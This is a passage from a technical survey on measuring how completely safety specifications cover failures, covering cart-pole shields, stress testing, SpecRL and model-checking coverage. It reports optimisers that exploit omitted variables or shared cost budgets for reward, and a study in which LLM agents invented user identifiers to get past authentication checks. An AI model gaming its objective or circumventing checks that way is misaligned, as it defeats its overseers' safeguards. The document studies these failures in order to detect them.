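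The second remedy is for a person to watch the state and update the objective, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, the machine destroys a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as its gains require. They then define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

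$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the objective mentions the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, any improvement close enough to the current state also raises utility.

In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$, which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two. The designers' original objective is therefore right at first, but it stops being right at $(5,5,5,5)$, where all the sensitivities are equal. The person must step in before the machine moves far past that point. The guarantee holds only if the machine changes the world little between checks.

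The remedies can reach the best state when combined. At each stage, the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others fixed. Trading revenue against diversity takes the system from $(1,1,7,7)$ to $(5,1,5,7)$, with a utility of 18. Trading engagement quality against well-being then gives $(5,5,5,5)$ and a utility of 20.

Neth doubts that anyone could do this in practice. The person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and designers use incomplete objectives because they can't do that. He suggests a weaker rule of stopping when things start getting worse. This requires knowing only the direction of change, although he warns that effects can be delayed and that something else may be the cause. With the cart, there may also be no sign of trouble before the fall, because nothing gets worse as it rolls towards the edge.

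### Naming every attribute may not be enough

Neth also notes that an objective can be wrong even if it leaves no attributes out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this point by studying objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but weigh them against one another differently than people do.

Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded, some objective that includes every attribute drives utility down to $\eta$ or below under every optimisation method if and only if the frontier contains a state with utility of at most $\eta$. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that rise with both are highest where the agent serves the most meals and sacrifices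 satisfaction completely.

In the recommendation example, if the objective includes all four attributes but weights revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others, the machine ends with about 9.9 units of revenue and 1.0 of each other attribute. The resulting utility is 12.8, lower than the 14.1 achieved with the objective that omitted two attributes. The lowest utility on this frontier is 10, when every attribute except revenue is zero, so sufficiently bad weights can bring utility arbitrarily close to 10.

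Cross and colleagues also consider objectives that are correct in almost every state. They describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. If an objective matches human values on the three safe settings but scores the crash highest, a strong optimiser will choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an objective that is wrong about only one of them is wrong about less than 0.1% of them.

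Cross and colleagues say that such objectives exist, but they do not claim that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce, which their model does not include.

### Why the theorems do not carry over to safety conditions

All these theorems concern objectives that a machine maximises. A safety predicate is not such an objective, so Theorem 1 does not imply that an agent will push every variable missing from its safety condition to an extreme.

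The proof of Theorem 1 relies on being able to raise the score by giving up some of the unmentioned attribute. A predicate offers no such gain. It accepts a pole at 2° and a pole at 11° alike, so an agent whose only aim is to satisfy it gains nothing by sacrificing the cart's position for a more upright pole. Suppose the designers of the recommendation system require revenue and engagement quality to be at least 5 each, instead of maximising them. The states $(5,5,5,5)$, with a utility of 20, and $(5,5,0,0)$, with a utility of 10, both meet the requirement, so it does not determine which one the system reaches.

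*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a similar doubt about Russell's remark. The remark is probably true if the system pushes its chosen variables to unusual values, but it might not be if those variables only need to take plausible values. According to the post's title, minimising variance can also be dangerous, so a requirement to hold something extremely steady should not be considered harmless just because it sets a target instead of a maximum.

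The trade also requires a shared resource, such as the 100 units that revenue and diversity compete for. The cart's position and the pole's angle do not compete, because moving the cart to the edge does not make the pole easier to balance. An agent whose safety condition covers only the angle may still run off the track, but it does so by drifting or because moving there increases its reward.

The theorems are more relevant to the reward that an agent maximises within its safety condition. For example, a warehouse robot might earn more reward for faster deliveries and have to keep a safe distance from people. Faster driving heats the battery, but neither the reward nor the safety condition includes temperature. The robot can therefore earn more by running the battery closer to overheating, much as in the proof of Theorem 1, and the distance rule doesn't prevent this. This combination of reward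 and safety condition is the most dangerous, because better training makes the failure more likely.

The result of Cross and colleagues applies only to some kinds of constraint. If a predicate sets separate limits on angle and position, the agent cannot make up for leaving the track by holding the pole straighter. A constrained Markov decision process with a single cost budget allows this trade. Suppose each step adds a cost of 1 if the angle is out of range and 1 if the position is out of range, and the budget is 10 per episode. The designer may have expected the budget to cover a few brief wobbles of the pole. An agent that gets more reward by driving right can use all 10 on position, even though a single step out of range would be enough for the cart to leave a real track.

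## Measuring coverage against observed failures

Predicting whether an omitted variable will cause a failure requires knowledge of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. After a system has failed several times, an engineer can instead count the recorded failures that occurred without violating the safety predicate.

### Missed failures and false alarms

The missed-failure rate is the share of observed failures in which the system never violated the safety predicate. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the system violated the predicate at least once.

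| | Violated the predicate | Never violated it |
|---|---|---|
| **Run failed** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Run succeeded** | $c$ | $d$ |

$$\text{missed-failure rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantities to score programs that predict failures. Its "recall" is one minus the missed-failure rate.

Measuring the missed-failure rate requires runs labelled as failures independently of the predicate, with the predicate's variables logged for each run. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs labelled as successes, so accident reports can supply only the first rate. Both rates are necessary because a predicate that rejects every state is useless even though it misses no failures.

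Judging each run as a whole can hide an omission. Suppose the angle limit is 3°, the pole wobbles to 4° and recovers, and ten seconds later the cart leaves the track with the pole upright. The run counts as caught because the pole exceeded the limit, although the wobble had nothing to do with the cart leaving the track. Also checking the predicate at the moment of failure would show that it did not cover this failure.

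### The same predicate under two policies

The following numbers are invented. An untrained agent and an agent with a shield whose predicate covers only the pole's angle each run for 1,000 episodes.

| | Untrained, no shield | With the angle shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pole falls | 990 | 0 |
| Cart exits | 10 | 40 |
| Missed-failure rate | 1% | 100% |
| Uncovered failures per 1,000 episodes | 10 | 40 |

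Both columns use the same predicate. Without the shield, most episodes end when the pole falls, before the cart can get far. The shield keeps the pole up, so the cart has time to reach the edge.

Total failures fell from 1,000 to 40, so a rate of 100% does not mean that the shield made the system worse overall. A shield that works perfectly removes every failure that violates the predicate, so every remaining failure is uncovered, however many there are. The number of uncovered failures per episode is then more informative than the rate. The engineer can infer almost nothing about the shielded system from the 1% measured before the shield was installed, and has to measure coverage again with the shield running.

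A shield that enforces the predicate prevents violations, so the observed false-alarm rate is always zero. To measure the true rate, the engineer must use a monitor that records violations without intervening, preferably in a simulator.

Further training can also make old measurements obsolete. Researchers often test an agent against failures recorded during training, when the agent was still changing. Xu and colleagues reran such recorded tests with the final agent on three tasks: parking a car, keeping a simulated humanoid upright, and driving around a track using camera images.

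| Task | Tests rerun | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed | Failure rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6%, 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0%, 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5%, 12.8% |

The humanoid's failure rate hardly changed, but more than half of the individual failures were different. A rate of 7.0% implies about 745 recorded failures, so nearly 60% of them had disappeared and a similar number of new ones had replaced them. Some of this turnover is chance, because outcomes can vary between runs, and Xu and colleagues warn that labels from a single run are noisy. The experiment had no safety predicate, so it doesn't show how much a missed-failure rate would change as the failures change.

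### Searching for uncovered failures

A well-trained agent may fail too rarely for random testing to reveal much. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained a cart-pole agent that failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests. Random testing took 491.5 tests on average to find a first failure, while their method took 62.65. Their method tests the most extreme positions, speeds and angles first, then fills the largest gaps between earlier tests.

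MDPFuzz, a search guided partly by low reward, took 2,341.4 tests, far worse than chance. Every passing run earned the same reward of 500, so the search could not use reward to tell which runs had nearly failed. Reward is likely to be just as unhelpful for finding uncovered failures, because a cart drifting towards the edge with its pole upright earns full reward until it reaches the edge.

To search for uncovered failures, the tester counts a run as a hit only if it fails and satisfies the predicate throughout. This is easy to do with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure in a simulator. A second agent controls disturbances, such as gusts of wind, while the system under test responds as usual. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrates the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system.

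*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) lets the tester choose the set $E$ of states to reach. The disturbing agent receives a reward of 0 for reaching $E$ and an infinite penalty if time runs out first. At every other step, its reward should be the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which penalizes unlikely disturbances more. (The paper's formula puts a minus sign in front of this logarithm, which would favour unlikely disturbances.) For the cart, $E$ would contain the states off the track in which the pole has never passed its limit, so the simulator must add a yes-or-no variable to the state to record whether the pole has passed it.

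Lee also describes a version that finds failures which occur in one system but not another. A tester could use it to look for failures that appear only when the shield is on.

#### A search for cart exits

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) searched for almost exactly the failures that an angle-only predicate misses in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their cart-pole test, only leaving the track counts as a fault, because it can cause damage, while a fallen pole is a normal way for an episode to end. The simulator stops as soon as the pole passes 12°, so the pole is still within that limit when the cart leaves the track, unless both exceed their limits in the same step.

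Their method, STARLA, is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent 1,500 times from random starts. Add 611 episodes from its training, favouring late ones, and train a classifier to predict from the states visited whether an episode contains a fault.
2. Score each episode on its total reward, its predicted probability of a fault and the agent's certainty, which is the average gap between the probabilities of its two likeliest actions. Low reward, a high fault probability and low certainty all make an episode more promising.
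3. Pick a promising episode, find another that passes through a similar state, and join the start of each to the end of the other. Two states are similar if the agent's estimates of future reward fall in the same band for every action.
4. Occasionally change the position, speed or angle slightly at one point in an episode, and let the agent continue from there.
5. Keep the best episodes and repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to ten generations.
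6. Replay the resulting episodes in the simulator, and keep those that the agent can carry out and that contain a fault.

A tester with a stricter predicate, such as a 3° limit, would also discard every episode in which the pole passed that limit, both when labelling the classifier's data and at the end.

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the search 20 times on an agent that lasted an average of 124 steps out of 200. With a budget of 5,441 episodes, STARLA found 2,367 cart exits on average and random testing found 1,789. When they also counted STARLA's 1,500 initial episodes, STARLA averaged 2,861 and random testing averaged 2,291. Both differences were statistically significant.

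About a third of the random episodes ended off the track, so random testing was enough to reveal this omission. Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute the high number to the standard reward, which does not help prevent exits. Politowicz and colleagues' agent learned to stay on the track with much the same reward, so losing later rewards sometimes teaches an agent to avoid the edge.

The comparison also favours STARLA somewhat. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one during the final replay, the program gives it the recorded state instead of the real one. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this because real sensors are imprecise, and report that 94% of the substituted states were within a cosine distance of 0.25 of the real ones. That distance allows an angle of up to about 41° between the two state vectors. Some of the exits may therefore require a sensor error, which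 random testing did not introduce.

Search helps more when failures are rare. DreamTest learns from the training log how the agent and its surroundings behave, simulates the episode that would follow from each proposed test, and ranks the tests by their predicted chance of failure. In the parking task, 50 tests chosen this way found an average of 6.6 new failures, against 0.5 for 50 random tests. The average rose to 14.5 when DreamTest started from recorded failures and altered them step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure.

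#### What a search result means

A search can prove that an uncovered failure exists, but its hit rate does not estimate how often such failures happen in use, because the search selects tests that look likely to fail and may find the same failure repeatedly. In one of Xu and colleagues' driving experiments, 36.8 of 50 tests failed on average, but 33.0 of those were exact replays of failures already in the training log.

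A search that finds no uncovered failures is weak evidence that the specification is complete. On the cart-pole, Lin and colleagues found that one search method found many failures but missed a group in which the cart started at rest near the left end of its range. They report that adding more tests hardly helped, because the method kept returning to failures it had already found. It is sensible for an engineer to search for kinds of uncovered failure first, then use random runs of the current, shielded agent to estimate how common they are.

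### Scoring a specification on known-wrong answers

Researchers who study program specifications measure coverage without waiting for failures. They test a specification on outputs they know are wrong and calculate the share it rejects, which is called test-based completeness.

In this field, a specification is "sound" if it accepts everything the correct program does, and "complete" if it rejects everything else. These terms are easy to confuse with those used for safety predicates, because a complete specification corresponds to a sound safety predicate.

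*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) used the measure to check existing specifications. One that a dataset's makers had labelled strong scored only 0.6.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the score as a reward for training language models to write specifications in Dafny. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The verifier cannot detect when a specification is too weak, since every program meets a specification that requires nothing.

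To build the tests, a language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and a language model then proposes wrong outputs. For example, suppose a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and 99 for the empty list. One specification applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. A second specification adds the condition that the result must be an element of the list. It also rejects 14 and 100, so it scores 3/4, but it still accepts 99 because it doesn't cover the empty list.

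#### SpecRL's results

The maximum reward is 1. A model earns 0.05 for producing usable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets the specification, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs rejected. It gets the last part only if the proof succeeds.

Huang and colleagues trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model and tested them on 232 longer, held-out programs with 2,913 wrong outputs. The table gives results for the largest model (7 billion parameters), with eight attempts per program. The last column is the share of programs for which Dafny could prove that the new specification was at least as strong as an existing reference.

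| Training | Compiled | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 78.9% | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Reward for matching the reference | 82.3% | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 83.6% | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

SpecRL did best on every measure, although its specifications still accepted most wrong outputs. One program, which checks whether a name appears in a list, suggests why a reference specification is a poor target. The reference required only that a "yes" be correct, so it accepted a false "no" and rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model trained to match the reference added a condition for the first item in the list. Its specification earned full reward but rejected only 5 of the 8. SpecRL's reward kept rising until the specification covered the whole list and rejected all 8.

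In an experiment on a smaller model, removing the verification stage from the reward left completeness as the only goal. The share of wrong outputs rejected per attempt rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of programs verified fell below its level before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write specifications that reject a great deal, including correct behavior. False alarms should be reported alongside missed failures for the same reason.

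#### What carries over to control

An engineer can score a safety predicate in the same way. Starting with an upright pole on a centred cart, the engineer constructs four failures by tilting the pole 15° to either side or moving the cart 2.5 units to either side. The angle-only predicate rejects two of the four, and adding a position limit makes it reject all four. Unlike the missed-failure rate, this score does not depend on the policy, because no agent has to run.

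The overall coverage score depends on which failures are in the test list. Adding ten more fallen poles would raise the angle-only predicate's score from 2 of 4 (50%) to 12 of 14 (86%), but the predicate would still permit every cart exit. The tester should therefore report a separate score for each kind of failure.

The labels are harder to carry over. Huang and colleagues use deterministic programs, so any altered output for a given input is wrong. But a cart moved 1 unit from the centre is just as safe as a centred one, so a person has to decide which altered states are failures. To include a cart at 2.5 units among the tests, that person must already suspect that position matters.

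SpecRL includes a step that could help with this. After building a set of tests, the program prompts a language model for wrong outputs that the specification might still accept, and adds tests for them. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) also checks completeness by searching for a wrong output that the specification accepts, trying random outputs first and then small changes to the correct one. For the cart, the equivalent would be to look for failures that could happen with the pole upright. Nobody in these studies tried this approach on a control task.

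Huang and colleagues caution that a specification that rejects every test is not thereby proven accurate, because the tests are finite. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) applies the same caution to tests like those in *MutDafny* (2025), which alter the program instead of its output, because catching an altered program shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output.

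### What zero missed failures can prove

Suppose an engineer examines $n$ failures and finds that every one violated the predicate. If each failure has an independent probability $q$ of being uncovered, the chance of seeing none is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest value of $q$ that the data leave plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

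| Failures examined, none uncovered | Missed-failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the invented example, 1% of the untrained agent's failures were cart exits. A sample of 100 failures from that agent would contain no cart exit about 37% of the time.

Collecting such samples takes many episodes when the agent rarely fails. At the failure rate of Lin and colleagues' cart-pole agent, collecting 299 failures would take about 132,000 random episodes. With a perfect shield, every remaining failure is uncovered and there are no caught failures to count, so the engineer can apply the formula to episodes instead. If 1,000 shielded episodes pass without a failure, uncovered failures could still occur in up to 0.3% of episodes.

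The formula assumes that the failures are an independent random sample of those that occur when the deployed policy runs in its actual conditions. Failures found by a directed search do not meet this assumption, and neither do 33 replays of old crashes. Test episodes must also last as long as episodes in actual use, since a cart that needs ten seconds to reach the edge will not reach it in a four-second test.

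#### Failures nobody labels

Increasing the sample size does not help with a kind of failure that the labels leave out. The 1,000 runs of the untrained agent produce three different results, depending on what the tester counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Missed by the angle-only predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Pole falls only, as in Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* | 990 | 0% |
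| Pole falls and cart exits, as in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* | 1,000 | 1% |
| Cart exits only, as in Zolfagharian and colleagues' test | 10 | 100% |

With the labels in the first row, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the missed-failure rate. The limit is correct for pole falls, but ten carts ran off the track and the tester recorded those runs as successes. A million more pole falls would bring the limit close to zero but would not reveal any cart exits.

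This is most likely to happen when the same person or code defines both the predicate and the failures. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because only the user knows what was intended. On a real machine, repair bills, emergency stops and operator complaints can supply failure labels independent of the predicate. With such labels, a cart breaking at the end of its track counts as a failure even if the pole was still upright when the cart got there.

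## Measuring coverage from the specification and the model

An engineer can also look for gaps before a failure by examining the safety predicate and a model of the system together. Chip designers have worked on this problem since the late 1990s. Their software can prove that a circuit satisfies every listed property, but not that the list is complete.

### Comparing two lists of variables

The simplest check compares the variables that can cause failure with those the predicate depends on. If the cart's track has ends but the predicate depends only on the pole's angle, the check shows that the cart's position is missing.

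A predicate can mention a variable without depending on it. For example, "The pole is within 12° of vertical, and the cart is either on the track or off it" mentions the cart's position, but changing the position never changes whether the predicate is true. To show that a predicate depends on position, the engineer must find two states that differ only in position, one where the predicate is true and one where it is false.

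This check takes a few minutes and needs no simulator, but a predicate can depend on every relevant variable and still accept failures. A position limit of 3 units passes the check, although the track ends at 2.4. In the nine-cell example, "angle in the middle and position not left" also passes, although it accepts an upright pole at the right-hand end.

A clause that never applies also passes. If the predicate requires the cart to stay on the track whenever its motor is off, but the motor is always on, the cart can leave the track without violating that clause. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi call this vacuous satisfaction in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*. For example, a system that never receives a request satisfies the rule that every request must eventually be granted. They mention a verification tool, FormalCheck, that records which variables and values it never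 used while checking a design.

The comparison can also raise false alarms, as with the 60 km/h speed limit that is sound although it omits the road surface.

### Changing the model and checking again

A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model to decide whether a temporal-logic formula holds. If the formula fails, the checker returns a run that violates it, but if the formula holds, most checkers give no further information.

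Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, pointed out that a bug can escape even the exhaustive search of a model checker if the faulty behavior violates none of the properties. Measuring coverage by what a test activates, as software testers do, doesn't help here because a model checker visits every reachable part of the design, as *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* explains. It is more useful to check whether changing something in a state would make any property fail.

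Hoskote, in *Property coverage in formal verification*, a patent assigned to Intel, defines coverage for one yes-or-no signal at a time, called the observed signal. An engineer could apply the definition directly as follows:

1. Confirm that the model $M$ satisfies every property.
2. Choose an observed signal $q$ and a reachable state $s$.
3. Flip $q$ in $s$, leave everything else alone, and check the properties again.
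4. If a property now fails, count $s$ as covered for $q$. If they all still hold, count it as uncovered.
5. Repeat for every other reachable state.

Write $R$ for the set of reachable states, $\varphi$ for the properties taken together, and $\hat M_{s,q}$ for the model with $q$ flipped in $s$. The covered set and the coverage score are

$$C_q = \{\, s \in R : \hat M_{s,q} \not\models \varphi \,\}, \qquad \text{coverage of } q = \frac{|C_q|}{|R|}.$$

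An uncovered state in this sense is one where no property checks the signal. Such a state may be safe, so it differs from an uncovered failure.

Hoskote gives the example of a counter with the property "if neither stall nor reset is on and the count is below 5, the count rises by 1 at the next step". The model checker explores every state to verify this, but it checks the count only in states that immediately follow one where the condition held, so a counter whose reset does nothing would pass.

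The patent's software reports the coverage percentage, lists uncovered states and can print a shortest run to one of them. The engineer reads these runs for hints about which property to add. Hoskote recommends measuring coverage after normal verification is over and the user is reasonably confident that it is complete.

#### Computing coverage without checking every change

Rechecking the model for every state is slow. On a cart-pole grid of 810,000 cells, changing each of the four variables once in each cell would take 3.24 million checks.

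Hoskote's algorithm derives the covered states from the structure of the formula. For "the pump runs until the tank is full", it counts the pump's signal as checked in every state before the tank first fills, and the "full" signal as checked in the state where the tank first fills. Any part of a formula that doesn't involve the observed signal covers no states. The algorithm has the same order of complexity as model checking but accepts only a restricted class of formulas.

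The algorithm trades accuracy for speed. Chockler and colleagues found that the covered set can depend on how the engineer words a formula, so two equivalent formulas can get different scores. The algorithm even gives some coverage to a formula that checks nothing because it is true whatever the signal does.

Coverage is easier to measure when the safety predicate must hold at every step. If changing a variable in a state affects only that state, the engineer doesn't need a model checker. They can take states from a log, change one variable at a time and re-evaluate the predicate.

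### Coverage of the nine-cell cart

Suppose a shield always keeps the pole upright but doesn't restrict the cart's position. The system can then reach the three of the nine cells where the angle is in the middle, and all three satisfy the angle-only predicate.

The definition above is for yes-or-no signals, but we can extend it to a variable with three values by changing the variable to each of its other two values. All six possible changes to the angle, two in each reachable cell, violate the predicate. None of the six possible changes to the position violates it, so coverage is 100% for the angle and 0% for the position.

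The designer sees the coverage score of zero and adds the missing condition, "position in the middle". The unchanged model now fails the check, and the model checker exposes the controller's fault by returning a run in which the cart reaches the end of the track with its pole upright.

The score for position would have been zero even if the controller had always kept the cart in the middle. This score can therefore reveal an omission before any failure occurs, whereas a missed-failure rate can only be calculated from failures. That is useful in reinforcement learning because a later policy may enter states that the specification allows but the current policy never reaches.

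### Changes that also affect what happens next

Chockler and colleagues distinguish output signals, which only label a state, from control signals, which influence later states. A cart's position is a control signal because it determines where the cart can go next. Flipping a control signal in a state redirects every transition into that state to its twin, a state that is identical except for that signal.

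In the nine-cell example, changing the centre cell's position from middle to left sends every run that would have entered that cell to the left-hand end of the track. The shield balances the pole equally well there, so the angle-only predicate still does not detect the change.

The result would be different if hitting the end of the track knocked the pole over. Suppose the controller normally keeps the cart centred. Redirecting the cart to the end would then make the pole fall and violate the angle condition, so position would count as covered even though no property mentions it. A monitor on the angle would record the crash, but only after the cart had hit the end.

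Chockler and colleagues also propose a coarser test, which fixes a control signal at one value throughout the model. For the nine-cell cart, this means checking the predicate with the position fixed at left, then middle, then right. Suppose the controller keeps the cart centred and the predicate is "angle in the middle and position not left". Fixing the position at left causes a violation, but fixing it at right does not, which shows that the predicate fails to rule out the right position. Fixing it at the middle also causes no violation, but this doesn't indicate a gap because the cart was already there.

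Engineers can't measure the coverage of an "always" condition by deleting parts of the model. If the pole stays upright in every run, it also stays upright in any subset of those runs. Chockler and colleagues note that a property required of all runs still holds when states are removed, so it would cover no states under a definition based on removal.

#### Variables that the environment controls

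Chockler and colleagues exclude input signals from coverage because the environment sets them. The model must already allow every input value, so flipping one is meaningless. This makes sense for a circuit, since its designer cannot choose what arrives on its input pins.

Structural coverage does not score inputs, which for a robot or a car include many of the variables that matter most, such as wind, ice and pedestrians. If a car's speed limit omits the road surface, structural coverage gives no score for the surface, but comparing the specification's variables with the model's would still flag the omission.

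### What a full score leaves open

A predicate with limits of 12° on the angle and 3 units on the position can have full coverage for both variables. In any reachable state it accepts, moving the cart to position 5 violates the predicate, so every such state is covered for position. The predicate still accepts a cart at position 2.7, which is off the track.

A low score can be equally misleading. Chockler and colleagues say that it can mean either an incomplete specification or redundant parts in the system. On a robot, it can also mean that a variable, such as the colour of an indicator light, has nothing to do with safety. An engineer who added conditions until every variable reached 100% would restrict the light's colour without making the robot safer.

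Structural coverage compares the safety predicate with the model and does not use the failure set, so it needs no labelled failures but cannot show that the predicate is sound.

### Looking at everything the specification permits

Chockler and colleagues describe another early method, which builds a system called a tableau that satisfies the specification and includes every behavior it allows. Software then compares the tableau with the real system. For a cart that stays in the centre cell, the tableau of the angle-only predicate has two extra cells, where the pole is upright and the cart is at one end of the track or the other, and these are exactly the failures the predicate does not cover.

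The method is stricter than most engineers would want, because a system passes only if it matches the tableau step by step. Chockler and colleagues object that a specification should be much more abstract than the system it describes. For example, if a controller keeps the cart within 1 unit of the centre and the predicate correctly allows 2.4, the comparison flags every position between 1 and 2.4 units, although all of them are safe. In reinforcement learning, the behaviors that the specification allows but the system never shows are still worth examining, because they include ones that a shield might allow in the next policy.

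*On Verifying Designs With Incomplete Specification* (2020) derives properties from the design itself. If a derived property does not follow from the specification, the specification is incomplete. A person then decides whether the property should be added to the specification or is unwanted, in which case the design has a bug. For example, a cart that stays centred has the property "the position is always in the middle", which the angle-only predicate doesn't imply.

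No such property can be derived for a cart that wanders off the track. For cases like this, the same paper generates false properties, which the design violates, to imitate requirements that nobody wrote down. One example would be "The cart never reaches the right-hand end." A test run to the end of the track violates this property, and anyone who watches the run can see that it is a failure.

### Tracing hazards to variables

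With all these methods, a person must eventually decide whether position matters. Hazard analysis provides a basis for that decision by starting from the harm to avoid and working back to the variables that contribute to it.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, is a widely used method. The analysts first list the losses that people want to avoid, such as an injury or a broken machine, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, showing which controller acts on what and which measurements come back to it. For each control action, they ask when it would be hazardous:

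- not to take it
- to take it
- to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for ways in which each of these could happen, such as a faulty sensor or a wrong belief about the state.

For the cart, one answer is "pushing right is hazardous when the cart is near the right-hand end and moving right". The variables to trace are those in the "when" clause, position and velocity. Look-ahead can handle velocity, but the specification needs a separate condition for position.

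The table traces four possible hazards for a cart-pole on a laboratory bench. The hazards are illustrative and do not come from a published analysis.

| Hazard | Variable | In the simulator's state? | In the angle-only predicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pole falls | Pole angle | Yes | Yes |
| The cart hits the end of the track | Cart position | Yes | No |
| The motor overheats | Motor temperature | No | No |
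| Someone reaches onto the track | Distance between hand and cart | No | No |

The predicate covers one of the four hazards. Measuring structural coverage on the simulator could have revealed that the predicate omits position, but not that it omits the last two variables.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, and it lists insufficient specification as a cause. It therefore applies to a lane-keeping system that meets its specification when that specification ignores ice. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and it calls for manufacturers to reduce the set of scenarios that are both hazardous and unknown.

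### Coverage as what a language can express

Coverage has another meaning in recent work on agents that use large language models to plan tasks and carry them out by calling software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for such agents. It defines representational coverage $C$ as the fraction of a deployment's safety properties that the specification language can express.

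$C$ is an upper bound on the share of hazards that a specification in a given language can address directly. A language that allows limits on the simulator's four state variables can express conditions for the first two hazards in the table, so $C$ is 50%. The angle-only predicate covers 25% of the hazards. The designer could add a position limit or delete the predicate and $C$ would stay at 50%, because it doesn't depend on which conditions the designer has written.

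Dantas and colleagues treat $C$ as an incomplete measure of safety and combine it with running time and the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. Their rule is to choose the system with the highest safe success rate among those that meet a minimum $C$ and a limit on running time. No study in their review reports all three measures consistently enough for them to apply the rule.

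The safe success rate cannot make up for an omission either, because it judges safety by the written property.

Even a property that can be expressed may still be written incorrectly. The survey cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o, an older language model, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. About 96% of its translations were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of these figures as very low because they come from a single benchmark. The benchmark also covers planning problems, so it doesn't measure how often models get safety conditions wrong.

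The survey's comparison of seven verification and enforcement systems is closer to a search for omitted variables. Most of the systems address the order of actions and the safe use of tools. Six do not address whether an agent's credentials are genuine, and the seventh does so only partly. For example, a rule that an agent must log in before it reads an account constrains the order of the two steps. If the rule does not check whose account number the agent used, an agent can satisfy it with an invented number.

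In one study in the survey, agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The monitor blocked those attempts too, and the agents kept trying until the task stalled. This shows that the variable matters in practice, but the failure was not an uncovered one.

### Variables missing from the model

The main objection to structural coverage is that it can only test variables that the model contains. For example, a shield built on a grid of pole angles and angular velocities has no cart position to change. A predicate that checks only the angle can therefore score 100% for the angle on that model, and the coverage report won't show that the cart's position on the track is missing.

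Part of the answer is to measure coverage on the fullest simulator available instead of on the shield's simplified model. On the standard four-variable cart-pole, the same predicate scores zero for position. If a shield keeps the pole up regardless of the cart's position, the cart's velocity is also irrelevant to the predicate. The procedure of Simão and colleagues discards both variables when the cost depends only on the angle. A shield builder can therefore leave them out, but an engineer measuring coverage should ask whether they belong in the predicate.

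A score computed only from the simulator and the predicate cannot show whether the predicate misses a failure caused by something the simulator omits. Suppose two carts have the same simulator and the same predicate, which checks only the angle. One cart runs on an endless track, and the other runs on a track with ends that the simulator omits. Both carts get the same score, although the predicate is sound only on the endless track. A fuller simulator has the same limitation, since it too will leave something out.

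Chockler and colleagues observe that a behavior missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too, because the designer often wrote the specification. In reinforcement learning, the team that writes the specification may also write the simulator and the reward, so it may leave the same variable out of all three.

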